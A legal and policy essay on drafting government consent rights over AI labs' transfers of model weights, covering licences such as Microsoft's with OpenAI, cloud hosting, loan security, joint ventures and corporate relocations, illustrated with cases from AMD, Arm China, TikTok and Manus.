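Hours after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, wrote that Microsoft had "full access to everything we need" (*A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella*, 2023). In a later interview quoted by Windows Central, he claimed that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft would have "all of the rights to continue the innovation", as well as the people, the computing power and the data.

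Nadella was reassuring customers when he made the remark, which is a reason to discount it a little. He was asked about it under oath in May 2026, during Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, The American Bazaar reported. SemiAnalysis' *Microsoft Swallows OpenAI's Core Team* claimed that Microsoft had legal rights and access to the weights of GPT-4. It left open whether Microsoft could also use the model's training data and code, although all of it sat on Microsoft's servers.

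Under the terms announced since, Microsoft could probably do the following after a split:

- keep running the OpenAI models it already had, and sell them inside its own products;
- train those models further on its own data, as Nadella told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that it planned to do;
- use OpenAI's research methods until 2030, if nobody had verified AGI before then;
- use OpenAI's chip designs, since Nadella told Patel that Microsoft had access to all of that work.

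Microsoft would lose whatever OpenAI trained afterwards, along with the daily help of OpenAI's researchers. The companies' statements don't cover what would happen to the licence if one side broke the contract. If OpenAI went bankrupt, Section 365(n) of the US Bankruptcy Code would give Microsoft some protection. It lets a licensee keep its rights to copyrights, patents and trade secrets when the bankrupt owner abandons the licence, provided the licensee keeps paying any royalties due. The owner wouldn't have to supply anything new.

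Whether Microsoft could build the next model alone is much less certain. Patel pointed out to Nadella that Microsoft's latest text model ranked 36th on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where people vote between models' answers, despite Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology. Nadella replied that the model was small, trained on about 15,000 chips, and that duplicating GPT would waste Microsoft's computing power. That is plausible, and until October 2025 Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI had apparently restricted its own pursuit of AGI. The ranking therefore doesn't prove that Microsoft lacked the ability, but it does suggest that a licensee with the weights, though able to keep today's model indefinitely, may still need years, or the lab's staff, to build a better one.

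### How the law classifies licences

Section 101 of the US Copyright Act defines a "transfer of copyright ownership" to include an exclusive licence, even one limited in time or place, and to exclude a non-exclusive one. A transfer must be in writing and signed, and an exclusive licensee can sue for infringement of the rights it holds.

British law has a similar effect. Under the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, an exclusive licensee doesn't become the owner, but it has the same rights and remedies against everyone except the owner as if it had. The British definition of an exclusive licence is narrower, because the licence must exclude the owner too. OpenAI kept selling access to GPT-3 after 2020, so Microsoft's licence might not have qualified.

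If a lab's articles borrowed US copyright law's definition of a transfer, Microsoft's licence would have counted as one in October 2025, when it was exclusive, and stopped counting in April 2026, when it became non-exclusive. Microsoft could do the same things with the models on both dates. The change affected only OpenAI's other partners, who could now get more rights to the models. Copyright law distinguishes between exclusive and non-exclusive licences to determine who may sue whom, but the government's concern here is where a model goes. Copyright is also a poor fit because it doesn't protect methods, and it is unsettled whether it protects weights, which an automated process produces.

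Whether national security laws cover a deal depends on what the recipient can do with the asset. Under section 9 of Britain's National Security and Investment Act 2021, a person gains control of an asset by acquiring a right or interest that lets them use it, or direct how others use it, to a greater extent than before, whether or not the right is exclusive or ownership passes. Assets include "ideas, information or techniques" with economic value, and the Act gives source code, algorithms and trade secrets as examples.

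Ministers used this power against a licence in the first deal they blocked under the Act. In July 2022 the business secretary, Kwasi Kwarteng, prohibited the University of Manchester from licensing a vision-sensing technology to Beijing Infinite Vision Technology, a Chinese company. The licence would have let the company develop, make and sell products based on two of the university's designs, SCAMP-5 and SCAMP-7. His stated reason was that the technology had both civilian and military uses. The university would have kept its designs, staff and laboratory, so a rule about losing assets would not have applied.

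A month earlier, Mario Draghi's government in Italy blocked a similar arrangement. Robox, an Italian maker of robot control systems, had agreed to license software technology to Efort, a Chinese robot maker that already owned a large minority stake in it. The government used Italy's "golden power", a set of legal powers over strategic companies that does not depend on holding a special share. The law covers acts that change the ownership, control or *availability* of a strategic asset. The word "availability" is useful to drafters because a licence can make a technology available to someone without changing who owns or controls it.

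Both governments acted under statutes, which they can apply to any company. A weakness of the British Act is that buyers must notify the government in advance only when they acquire certain companies. Notification is voluntary for assets, including licences, and if nobody notifies ministers, they have to find the deal before they can review it. A consent right in a lab's articles would make the lab responsible for bringing the deal to them.

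### Would Rolls-Royce's wording cover it?

Suppose a lab that has copied Rolls-Royce's Article 18 grants a foreign company a perpetual, non-exclusive licence to its best model and delivers the weights. The price is high enough to pass the 25% test, so the only remaining question is whether the lab has made a "disposal" of its assets.

The lab would have a strong case that it hasn't disposed of the model. English judges have held since *Thomas v Sorrell* in 1673 that a licence doesn't transfer property and only makes lawful what would otherwise be unlawful. The lab still has the model and can license it again the next day. Article 18 extended "disposal" to some share issues by subsidiaries, and the lab would argue that its drafters could have added licences too. Royal Mail's articles named exclusive licences separately from sales when protecting its trade marks, which suggests that drafters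 didn't expect the ordinary words to cover them.

The government's best reply relies on *UsedSoft v Oracle* (2012). In that case, the EU's Court of Justice decided that a customer who downloads a program and pays once for a licence with no time limit has bought that copy. It did not matter that Oracle had called the contract a licence. By the same reasoning, the lab has sold a copy of its model.

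But the lab could accept that argument and still win. Rolls-Royce doesn't dispose of part of its engine business each time it sells an engine. The lab would say that a copy made for a customer is also a product, and that the asset is the original, which it has kept. A court might reject this if the licence left the lab with nothing of value, as a perpetual licence that excluded even the lab could do. A non-exclusive licence leaves the lab with plenty of value, so it probably isn't a disposal.

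### Could the licensee continue alone?

The rule drafted earlier for asset sales forbids a lab to let outsiders *have* a protected item, so it already covers weights that the lab hands over. Licences need a further rule, because they can commit a lab long before it delivers anything. Microsoft's licence, for example, covers models that OpenAI will train in 2031. By the time one of them exists, OpenAI will already be obliged to provide it, and a minister who refused then would force the lab to break its contract.

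A definition based on effect could read as follows.

*The lab needs the special shareholder's prior written consent for any arrangement that would let another party run, modify or retrain a protected model, or train a comparable one, after the lab had stopped dealing with it. This test counts everything that the other party has received or has a right to receive. It ignores the name of the arrangement, its price, its length and whether it is exclusive.*

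To apply this test, the lab asks what the partner could still do if the lab cut it off completely the day after the arrangement took full effect. The length of the licence does not matter, because a partner with a one-year licence has the same file as one with a perpetual licence. The test counts rights to future delivery partly because of escrow, a common arrangement in which a software supplier leaves its code with a third party, who releases it to the customer if the supplier fails. A foreign customer with an escrow right to the weights would receive them only if the lab went bankrupt, which is when the government would least want them to leave.

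The words "train a comparable one" cover a licence of methods without weights. They will cause most of the disputes, because whether a partner could train a similar model depends on its staff and chips as well as on what the lab has taught it. The special shareholder could refer these disputes to technical experts. OpenAI and Microsoft agreed to let a panel decide a harder question, whether a system amounts to AGI.

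### Ordinary customers

A broad rule on licences would cover every customer, because anyone who opens a chatbot accepts terms that permit them to use the lab's software. If a lab's articles copied the British Act's wording, under which a right to *use* an asset is enough, the lab would on a literal reading need a minister's consent for each new subscriber. This problem does not arise under the Act because it exempts most purchases by consumers and because ministers review only the deals that worry them. Articles that require consent in advance don't filter deals in this way.

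Asking whether the other party could continue alone removes most of the problem, since a subscriber whose account closes has no model left. Labs and investors would still want certainty, so the articles should include an express exception:

*No consent is needed to let customers use a model through a service that the lab operates and can switch off, if they receive only the model's outputs and cannot obtain its weights, code or training methods.*

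The exception applies regardless of the customer's size or how much it pays. It also covers a customer that has the lab adapt a model to the customer's data, as long as the adapted weights stay with the lab.

| Arrangement | Could the other party continue alone? | Consent needed? |
|---|---|---|
| A subscriber uses the lab's chatbot | No | No |
| A bank pays the lab to adapt a model and uses it through the lab's service | No | No |
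| A bank runs the model on its own servers | Yes, with the current version | Yes |
| A software company may claim the weights if the lab goes bankrupt | Yes, after the release | Yes |
| Microsoft's licence, October 2025 (exclusive) | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft's licence, April 2026 (non-exclusive) | Yes | Yes |

Banks and hospitals that run a model on their own servers are a difficult case, because they may want to keep their data in their own buildings, and some will have no interest in copying the model. The lab should still have to ask the government for permission, because a thief or a foreign owner could take the weights from a bank as easily as from a careless lab. The standing permissions suggested earlier for testing bodies could extend to customers that meet a security standard. A cloud company that stores the weights so that the lab can serve its customers is in a different position,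 because it holds the file without a licence to use it.

### What the government could ask for

A government with a consent right could approve a licence on conditions instead of refusing it. OpenAI needed Microsoft's money and computing power in 2019, and a government that blocked the licence might have left it with neither. The government could have required that Microsoft not sublicense the weights, that it store them to an agreed security standard, and that its rights lapse if another company acquired Microsoft.

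The clause on future models needs the most care. In July 2019 OpenAI's best-known model was GPT-2, which wrote passable paragraphs but became incoherent after a page or so. An official who read the licence that summer would have had little reason to object. After several renegotiations, the rights that began with that deal now extend to whatever OpenAI releases until the end of 2032. A special shareholder's consent should therefore cover only models that exist when it is given, plus any that the lab trains within a fixed period, perhaps a year. The lab could promise its partner later models on condition that the government renewed its consent, and the partner would have to allow for the risk of refusal.

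## Does hosting a model in another company's cloud transfer it?

Many leading labs run their models on a cloud company's machines, so the cloud company stores complete copies of the weights, though it has no licence to use the models for itself. The rule drafted earlier for asset sales forbids a lab from letting outsiders "have" its weights, and a court could decide either way whether storing a file for its owner counts as having it.

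Serving a popular model takes many copies of its weights. The largest models don't fit in the memory of one chip, so the lab's software spreads the weights over a group of chips, and each group loads them from nearby storage drives. A lab that serves customers from data centers in Virginia, Ireland and Singapore normally keeps complete copies in all three places.

In the simplest arrangement, the lab rents bare machines and its own staff run the software. Cloud companies also sell access to labs' models through services they run themselves, such as Amazon Bedrock. AWS's *Data protection*, part of the technical manual of Amazon's cloud business, explains that after a lab delivers a model, AWS copies the lab's software for running and training it into an account that AWS owns and operates. There is one such account for each lab in each region. The lab cannot enter the account, which keeps customers'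 questions private but also prevents the lab from checking what happens to its model there.

### Custody, access and right

Drafters can assess a host more easily if they ask separately whether its machines store a copy of the model (custody), whether it can read the weights and run the model (access), and whether a contract or law lets it use the model for its own purposes (right).

| Who | Custody | Access | Right |
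|---|---|---|---|
| A host that keeps the keys to encrypted weights | Yes | Yes | No |
| A host that stores encrypted weights and has no keys | Yes | No | No |
| Microsoft, with OpenAI's models | Yes | Yes | Yes, through 2032 |
| A bank that has lent against the weights, before any default | No | No | Only if the lab defaults |
| A thief with a working copy | Yes | Yes | No |

For most hosting, the best test for a consent trigger is whether the host can read the model's weights. A trigger based on custody alone would require a lab to get permission for every rented server, while one based on legal rights alone would miss a host that could read the weights by breaking its contract or on its own government's orders. A host with access could also copy the weights very quickly. At 100 gigabits per second, an ordinary speed inside a data centre, copying a one-terabyte model takes 80 seconds.

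### Who holds the keys

Encryption scrambles a file so that only someone with the right key can read it. Labs and hosts can easily encrypt weights stored on a drive or moving between buildings. But when the model runs, the chip has to work on the unscrambled numbers, and whoever controls the machine may be able to read them from its memory.

Confidential computing, also called encryption in use, is meant to close that gap. It works roughly as follows:

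1. The chip sets aside a protected area that the host's own software cannot read.
2. It sends the lab a signed report of what it is and which software it is running. The signature relies on a secret that the manufacturer built into the chip.
3. The lab's key server, which should run on the lab's own machines, checks the report.
4. If the report is correct, the server sends a key that only the protected area can use, and the chip unlocks the weights there.

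Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, has offered confidential computing since its H100 generation. A host that uses it properly has custody of the weights but no access to them.

The most serious limit of this protection is that someone with physical access to the server may be able to break it, and a host always has that access. In October 2025 researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published an attack called TEE.fail. They placed a device costing less than $1,000 between a server's processor and its memory, and recovered secret keys from machines that used Intel's and AMD's versions of confidential computing. They could then make an unprotected machine pass for a protected one, including in a system with Nvidia's AI chips. Chip makers generally don't promise to defend against physical attacks.

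Many companies keep their encryption keys in a key-management service that the cloud company runs, which is convenient but leaves the keys and the encrypted file with the same host. Confidential computing also slows some workloads, and it can protect a model spread over hundreds of chips only if every chip and every connection between them supports it.

### What the FTC found

In January 2024, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition law, ordered five companies to answer questions about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The FTC's staff study, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), relies on what they supplied up to September 2024 and doesn't accuse anyone of breaking the law. Staff removed the names from most of the findings, so readers often can't tell which lab agreed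 to what.

At least two partnerships gave the cloud company access to the lab's models, training methods or source code, sometimes with a right to test or commercialise them. One cloud company called its partnership a "bridge" until its own model could compete. At least one partnership let employees of one company work in the other's teams, and one of the companies called these employees "the primary vehicle" for passing on technology.

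The cloud companies learned the labs' methods mainly because the labs had agreed to share them and their engineers worked together, and only a little because the companies stored the weights. A government could therefore allow the hosting and still refuse the sharing agreements and joint engineering.

The study found that Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider at the time. It also found that in at least one partnership, the lab had to keep the models on its partner's cloud on par with those it sold directly, so it could not release a new model itself before launching it there. A lab with that duty has promised to deliver copies of models it hasn't yet trained. If a special shareholder refused to let one of them go to the host, the lab would have to withhold it from all its customers or break its contract.

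The labs had also promised to spend much of their partners' investment on the partners' own cloud services. According to public reports, Anthropic committed to spend at least $4 billion with Amazon and at least $3 billion with Google. Moving to another host also takes time. FTC staff found a change in OpenAI's public code suggesting that OpenAI was still moving to Microsoft's cloud in December 2020, 17 months after the two companies announced their partnership.

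At least one partnership let the cloud company's executives advise the lab, and at least one gave the cloud company advance notice of important decisions. A cloud company can use such rights to influence a lab, but they don't transfer the lab's technology, and the rights-based clause for investors already covers most of them.

### Where the models are in late 2026

Google DeepMind runs its models in its parent's data centres, and xAI built its own in Memphis. OpenAI and Anthropic depend much more on other companies, including Microsoft, Amazon and Google.

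Anthropic sells its models through Google's, Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds. Those sales brought in 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. The figure comes from Anthropic's *Form S-1* (26 October 2026), the document an American company files before selling shares to the public. Anthropic must pay Google at least $114.5 billion by the end of 2033, Amazon $110 billion by the end of 2036, and Microsoft $44.9 billion, even if it doesn't use the computing capacity. These sums are far larger than those the FTC reported less than two years earlier.

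Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) reported that an earlier, confidential version of the filing warned that relying on so few partners could create conflicts of interest and reduce Anthropic's access to computing power. A special shareholder would worry less about a host withholding computing power than about a host keeping a model it should have deleted.

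The best-known site outside the United States is Stargate UAE, near Abu Dhabi, which the Emirati AI company G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank as the first phase of a larger campus. The planned cluster is one gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, and its first 200 megawatts were due in 2026. In late October it was unclear how far the work had progressed, according to The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026).

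G42 announced in 2025 that OpenAI and Oracle would operate the cluster, so American companies may control the machines while an Emirati company provides the site. That is better than giving G42 control of the machines, but the Emirati government could still order people into the building, and anyone who reached the servers could try a physical attack like TEE.fail.

War has made the location riskier. Iranian strikes damaged two AWS data centres in the UAE in March 2026, and an Iranian military video named Stargate as a target in April. A missile would destroy a copy of the weights without giving it to anyone, so the UAE's response could matter more for custody. It reportedly plans to replace the single campus with a network of smaller sites, some of them underground. A government that approved hosting at the original campus might not have approved the new sites, so its consent should specify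 the buildings as well as the country.

The nationality of the cloud company matters as well as the location of its servers. Under the American CLOUD Act of 2018, US authorities with the right court order can demand data that an American cloud company controls, even if the company stores it abroad. Nobody has publicly tested whether that would work for model weights. But a British lab that moved its weights from Virginia to Amazon's data centres in London could not assume that they were beyond the reach of American courts.

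### When custody turns into possession

A host can follow its contract for years and still end up with a model it can use, because some contracts change who may use a stored copy when a particular event happens.

**Step-in rights** let a customer, host or lender take over a service if the supplier fails to provide it. They are common in outsourcing and in the financing of power stations. A bank that relied on a lab's model might ask for the right to have the host keep the model running if the lab stopped doing so. The host already has the weights, so once the right applied it would need only the decryption keys.

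Source escrow, discussed earlier for licences, raises the same problem, but the word "escrow" can mislead. An answer on AWS's help forum, *is there any documentation on how aws bedrock can be hipaa eligible*, quotes older AWS wording that called the Bedrock accounts "escrow" accounts. A true escrow agent only stores the code, whereas AWS uses its copies of the models every day to serve customers.

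Insolvency is harder to control through a lab's articles. An administrator or bankruptcy trustee takes over the lab's assets and gets powers from insolvency law, so limits that bind the directors may not bind the administrator or trustee. In 2016 a Delaware bankruptcy judge refused to enforce a "golden share" that would have let a lender block the bankruptcy filing of Intervention Energy, an energy company. A government's veto over a transfer of weights serves a different purpose, and a court might be more willing to enforce it, but a government would be unwise to rely on it without a foreign-investment law behind it.

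In England, a repairer can keep a car until its owner pays the bill, but an unpaid host does not automatically have the same right over a customer's data. In *Your Response v Datateam* (2014), the Court of Appeal held that a company managing an electronic database had no such right, because the law does not treat data as something that a person can physically possess. A hosting contract could still expressly give the host a similar right.

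**Security for loans** is the event with a real example in lab financing. In July 2025 xAI raised $5 billion in debt and $5 billion in equity, and gave lenders collateral for at least some of the debt, according to SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk’s xAI raises $10B to upgrade its AI infrastructure* (2025). The law firm Davis Polk worked on two financings that together match the debt figure. Davis Polk's *xAI $2 billion term loan facility* describes a first-lien loan, which puts the lenders first in line for the collateral. Davis Polk's *xAI $3 billion senior secured notes offering* covers notes paying 12.5% interest and due in 2030.

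Neither description lists the collateral, so they don't settle whether the lenders had a claim on the weights of Grok, xAI's model. The debt has probably been repaid by now. In March 2026, lenders expected xAI and the social network X to repay in full the roughly $17.5 billion they owed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s X, xAI to Repay $17.5 Billion Debt as SpaceX IPO Nears* (2026).

If a lender has security over a lab's weights, American commercial law generally lets it sell or license them after a default. The lender isn't bound by the lab's articles in the way that the lab's directors are. The earlier suggestion that a lab could pledge its weights freely and seek consent only before the bank took possession therefore works only if the bank accepts the consent requirement in the loan agreement.

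Loans secured by chips are safer. SiliconANGLE notes that other AI companies have used their graphics cards as collateral. If one of these companies defaults while hosting a lab's model, the lender gets the cards, but their working memory empties when they lose power. The storage drives keep their contents, though, so a lender that took the whole data centre could get the drives and any keys the host held.

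### A trigger for hosting

A hosting clause could combine the tests of access, country and security. In plain words, it might read as follows.

*Without the special shareholder's prior written consent, the lab may not:*

- *store or run a protected model on machines where anyone outside the lab holds the keys to its weights or could otherwise read them;*
- *store or run one in a country, or with a host from a country, that the special shareholder hasn't approved;*
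- *give anyone security over the weights, or a right to take over the model or receive a copy if some event happens, unless the agreement requires the special shareholder's consent before that person can use the right.*

A strict reading of "could otherwise read them" would cover every host, because TEE.fail shows that a determined host may defeat the chip's protections. The special shareholder should publish a list of protections it accepts and revise it when researchers break one. A lab using a listed protection would then know that it complied.

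| What the lab does | Consent needed? |
|---|---|
| Rents 10,000 more chips from an approved host at an approved site, and keeps the keys | No |
| Lets a customer in Brazil use a model that runs in Virginia | No, because only outputs leave |
| Puts a new model on Bedrock, where AWS runs the account | Yes |
| Copies a model to Stargate UAE | Yes, unless the government has approved the country and the host |
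| Gives a bank a charge over all its assets, including the weights, on ordinary terms | Yes |
| Borrows against its own chips and keeps the drives and keys out of the deal | No |

The Bedrock row is the most awkward because it concerns a routine sale. If a government had to approve each new model on each cloud, a delay of a few weeks could cost Anthropic a large part of its income. The special shareholder could instead approve a host once, on conditions such as keeping the host's own model builders away from the weights, logging every copy, deleting old versions by a fixed date and, where the law allows, reporting any government demand for the weights.

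Withdrawing an approval would be expensive, since Anthropic would still owe Amazon money until 2036 for machines it could no longer use for its best models. A lab should therefore negotiate an exception before it signs a cloud contract, so that it can hold back a model or leave a site without penalty if the special shareholder refuses consent. Amazon or Google might charge more for this exception, and a small lab may not have the bargaining power to get it.

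Routine engineering could also breach the country test by accident. Cloud software often moves work to another region when a data centre fails, and nobody will ask a minister for permission first. The lab should restrict its software to approved countries and get its backup sites approved in advance, even if that means slower service during a large outage.

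## Can a joint venture or a relocation pass on what could not be sold?

A lab barred from selling its weights could put them into a company it owns jointly with the would-be buyer, or move to another country and sell itself from there. Neither step looks like a sale of the weights, and technology companies have tried both.

### Two steps to a 49% partner

Rolls-Royce's Article 18 lets assets move freely between group companies and treats an issue of new shares as material only if the parent loses control. Suppose a lab copies the article, replacing the reactor business with its model-building business, and a foreign company wants the lab's newest model.

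1. The lab transfers the weights, the training code and the contracts of 200 engineers to a new subsidiary, in return for 51 million shares. It needs no consent, because the subsidiary belongs to the group.
2. The subsidiary issues 49 million new shares to the foreign company for $4.9 billion. The lab's stake falls from 100% to 51%. This counts as a disposal, but not as a material one, because the lab keeps control.

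The foreign company now owns 49% of the subsidiary that owns the weights. It can negotiate for seats on the subsidiary's board, send its engineers to work there and ask for a licence. The subsidiary is still a group company, so the lab can keep giving it each new model without consent. The lab could also set up an almost empty venture with the foreign company first and transfer assets to it later.

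The article has one safeguard against a partner that takes over in practice. The parent also loses control if the share issue, together with "other arrangements", makes the subsidiary a "subsidiary undertaking" of an outsider. Under section 1162 of the Companies Act 2006, that can happen without a majority of the shares, for example if a contract lets the outsider direct the subsidiary's policies. So a partner that took 49% and a management contract would probably bring the deal within the minister's veto. But a partner that only wanted to learn how the model worked would not need such a contract, so it could avoid this safeguard.

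The government's best argument would be the aggregation clause, which requires the directors to add up connected disposals. The transfer within the group and the share issue plainly belong to one plan. But the exemption for transfers within the group opens with "nothing in this Article shall restrict", which on its face overrides the aggregation clause too. And a share issue that leaves the parent in control is not to be treated as material "in any event". Read literally, these two provisions would defeat the government's argument.

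A court might still treat these steps as a single transfer to the outsider, especially if the lab had signed with the partner before it created the subsidiary. The directors must also use their powers for proper purposes, and avoiding the minister's veto may not be one. No court appears to have ruled on Article 18, so this interpretation rests only on its text.

The rule made sense for reactors because Rolls-Royce, with 51% of the subsidiary, could still decide who bought them. A lab with 51% of a joint venture could also decide who bought its models, but it could not take back what its partner's engineers had learned.

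### What control of a venture is worth

The American chip designer AMD passed on its designs through a joint venture even though it kept control of part of the venture. In April 2016 it announced a $293 million licence of its processor technology to a joint venture with Tianjin Haiguang Advanced Technology Investment (THATIC). Fortune (2016) described THATIC as an investment unit of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

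The venture consisted of two companies, HMC and Hygon. AMD owned 51% of HMC and 30% of Hygon, by the later of two sets of figures in TechNode's *AMD claims no wrongdoing in passing US chip tech to China* (2019). Sugon, a Chinese supercomputer maker, controlled Hygon, according to Wccftech's *AMD Let China Develop x86 Chips For Supercomputers Through A Complex Deal*. Broadly, HMC held the licensed technology and had the chips made, while Hygon designed products around them and sold them in China. In 2018 Hygon produced a processor called Dhyana that was almost identical to EPYC, AMD's own server chip.

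CFIUS, the American committee that reviews foreign investments, did not review the deal. Its authority then covered only deals that gave a foreigner control of an American business, and no foreigner had gained control of AMD. According to Tom's Hardware's *AMD Fires Back at China Chip Accusations in Strongly Worded Statement*, The Wall Street Journal reported in 2019 that Pentagon officials had tried to get AMD to submit the venture for review and that AMD had refused.

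CRN's *AMD Disputes WSJ Story Claiming Chinese Joint Ventures Sidestepped U.S. Regulations* reported that AMD denied designing the structure to avoid American rules and that the Journal stood by its story. AMD also said that the technology did not involve its high-performance chips and that the Commerce Department had approved the sharing (Fortune, 2019). The near-identical chip makes the claim about the technology hard to accept without more detail, but I have no reason to doubt the approval. AMD's motives matter little to a drafter, because even if AMD did everything openly, the structure left the main investment reviewer with nothing to review.

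In June 2019 the Commerce Department barred AMD's Chinese partners from American technology, which in effect ended the venture. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, had already said that the company was licensing no further designs (Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Will Add AMD's China Joint Venture to Entity List*). The ban came three years after the licence and could not remove the designs from China. Hygon kept developing processors from them and listed its shares in Shanghai in 2022.

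Arm, the British chip designer, gave up control of its Chinese business and then found its remaining rights hard to use. In June 2018 Arm, owned by the Japanese group SoftBank, sold 51% of its Chinese subsidiary for $775 million to investors led by the fund manager Hopu. The joint venture, Arm China, had the exclusive right to license Arm's designs to customers in China.

Two years later Arm and Hopu agreed that the venture's chief executive, Allen Wu, had undisclosed conflicts of interest, and the board voted to dismiss him. Wu refused to leave. He could keep running the company because he was its registered legal representative and held its official seal, which Chinese companies use to sign binding documents. The local authorities didn't register his successors until April 2022. When Arm listed in New York in 2023, it told investors that it didn't control Arm China, which had supplied about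 24% of its revenue in the latest financial year. By then Arm had transferred its shares in the venture to a SoftBank company, keeping an indirect interest of about 5%.

Arm China's two main shareholders together could not remove one manager, Wu, for almost two years. A British minister with a special share in Arm could have given orders to Arm, but would have had no better way of controlling Wu than Arm did. Government consent is therefore most useful before the technology goes into a foreign venture.

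### The clause that Congress dropped

Senators John Cornyn and Dianne Feinstein tried to give CFIUS power over such ventures in FIRRMA, the foreign-investment bill they introduced in November 2017. They argued that China pressed American companies into joint ventures to get around CFIUS, and that Chinese companies then copied the technology at home (National Law Review quotes their statement).

As introduced, the *Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act of 2017* (Congressional Record, 2017) covered an American critical-technology company's contribution of "both intellectual property and associated support" to a foreigner "through any type of arrangement, such as a joint venture", except an ordinary customer relationship. It applied even if nobody bought shares in an American company, and regardless of who controlled the venture. It would probably have covered AMD's deal, because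 AMD contributed the designs and presumably helped its partners use them.

Because of the word "both", a company that licensed a patent without teaching anyone to use it would not have needed a review. That is reasonable for patents, which are public. But a foreign company that has a lab's weights needs much less help, because ordinary software can run them, so the lab's articles should cover a transfer of either weights or support.

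American technology companies strongly resisted this part of the bill, according to Cleary Gottlieb. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs (2018) explained the worry that the clause would probably cover joint development agreements and technology licences as well, because "arrangement" and "contribution" had no clear meaning. CFIUS would then have had authority over almost any transfer of technology from a critical-technology company to a foreigner, apart from ordinary sales. The bill let the committee exempt friendly countries, and transfers that other laws already dealt with adequately, but companies would have had to wait for regulations to learn how far those exemptions went.

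The Senate Banking Committee removed the clause before it approved the bill. American Action Forum's *The Current Status of Reforms to the Foreign Investment Review Process* calls this one of the committee's most consequential changes, because the clause would have extended CFIUS review from inbound investment to outbound transfers of technology. Stronger export controls replaced it, as JD Supra noted, and Congress passed them as the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

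Export controls apply to listed technologies, and the Commerce Department said in 2025 that it would withdraw its listing of advanced model weights. Since January 2025 a Treasury rule has restricted American investment in Chinese AI companies, including some joint ventures, but it doesn't apply to ventures in other countries. Neither rule would therefore necessarily stop an American lab from putting a model into a joint venture with, say, a Gulf state fund.

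The companies' objection was fair for a law that would have applied to every critical-technology business in the United States, but it is weaker against a special share, which binds one lab whose owners agreed to it. A lab still signs many research agreements, and a clause this broad would cover most of them unless the special shareholder gave standing permission for routine ones.

### A stake of 19.9%

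A law of April 2024 required the Chinese company ByteDance to sell the American business of its video app, TikTok, or face a ban. The law treated an app as foreign-controlled if owners from China or three other countries held at least 20% of the company behind it, directly or indirectly.

On 22 January 2026 ByteDance announced that it had completed a deal for a joint venture in which it holds 19.9%. The three managing investors, the cloud company Oracle, the private equity firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi investment firm MGX, each hold 15%, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *TikTok seals deal for new U.S. joint venture to avoid ban* (2026). Other investors, including the family office of Michael Dell, founder of the computer maker Dell, hold the remaining 35.1%. ByteDance's stake is larger than that of any managing investor. President Trump's order accepting the plan relied on ByteDance's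 holding being below the legal limit (House Republican Policy Committee's *Saving TikTok While Protecting National Security*).

The more valuable part of the deal was the algorithm that chooses which videos people see. China had added recommendation technology to its export-control list in 2020, so ByteDance could not sell the algorithm abroad without Beijing's permission. Press reports before the deal said ByteDance would license it instead. The venture retrains, tests and updates the algorithm on American users' data, and keeps it in Oracle's cloud. Reuters' sources said in 2025 that ByteDance would keep the e-commerce and advertising businesses in a separate, wholly owned division.

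From Beijing's perspective, then, the owner used a joint venture to pass on a technology it could not freely sell. According to a White House official, China agreed to this, so nobody evaded its controls. But if a lab's articles required consent only for a *sale* of its technology, the lab could transfer it through a joint venture without consent.

Besides setting a percentage limit, the 2024 law required an end to any operational relationship between the American app and ByteDance, including cooperation on the algorithm, and left the president to decide whether a deal met that condition. In October 2026 Politico reported that TikTok's American staff still worked regularly with ByteDance's international teams on new features and moderation, and still used ByteDance's messaging app, Lark. MeNow's *TikTok vendu aux Américains* (2026) points out that the report presented no evidence that the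 Chinese authorities could see American users' data or control what the app recommended. The venture's security chief, Will Farrell, was due to answer questions about Chinese influence at a House committee's round table on 15 December (Reuters' *TikTok participera à une réunion de la Chambre des représentants américaine*, citing The Information).

A second law, passed in 2022, bans from government devices any version of TikTok that comes from ByteDance or "an entity owned by ByteDance Limited". On 16 July 2026 the Justice Department's lawyers concluded that the ban no longer covered the app (Fox Business' *Trump Cabinet joins TikTok after DOJ clears platform for federal use* gives the date). Their opinion, *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act*, interprets "owned" as requiring a controlling stake, arguing in part that nobody would say an investor "owns" Meta merely because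 it holds some Meta shares.

Masnick, Bode and Gellis reply in *bytedance*, a collection of posts on the news site Techdirt, that Congress could have written "controlled" if it had meant that. I find the government's reading plausible as everyday English, but I think the reply is the stronger lesson for drafters. If a lab's articles referred to a company "owned by" a foreign state without defining the phrase, a lab with a 49% state partner could make the same argument as the Justice Department. If the government means to cover any state shareholding, the articles should say "in which a foreign state holds any shares".

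### Moving the company before the sale

Manus, which makes AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision), relocated from China to Singapore. Its parent, Butterfly Effect, was founded in Beijing in 2022. After the American venture firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment in spring 2025, Manus closed its Chinese offices and laid off staff there, and Butterfly Effect re-incorporated in Singapore. China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026) says that the move let the company avoid American restrictions on investment in Chinese AI.

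On 29 December 2025 Meta announced that it would buy Manus, reportedly for more than $2 billion. Chinese regulators began reviewing the deal in January and barred two of the co-founders from leaving China in March, according to The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*. On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, ordered the parties to cancel the deal, but Meta had already completed the purchase and begun putting the technology into its products.

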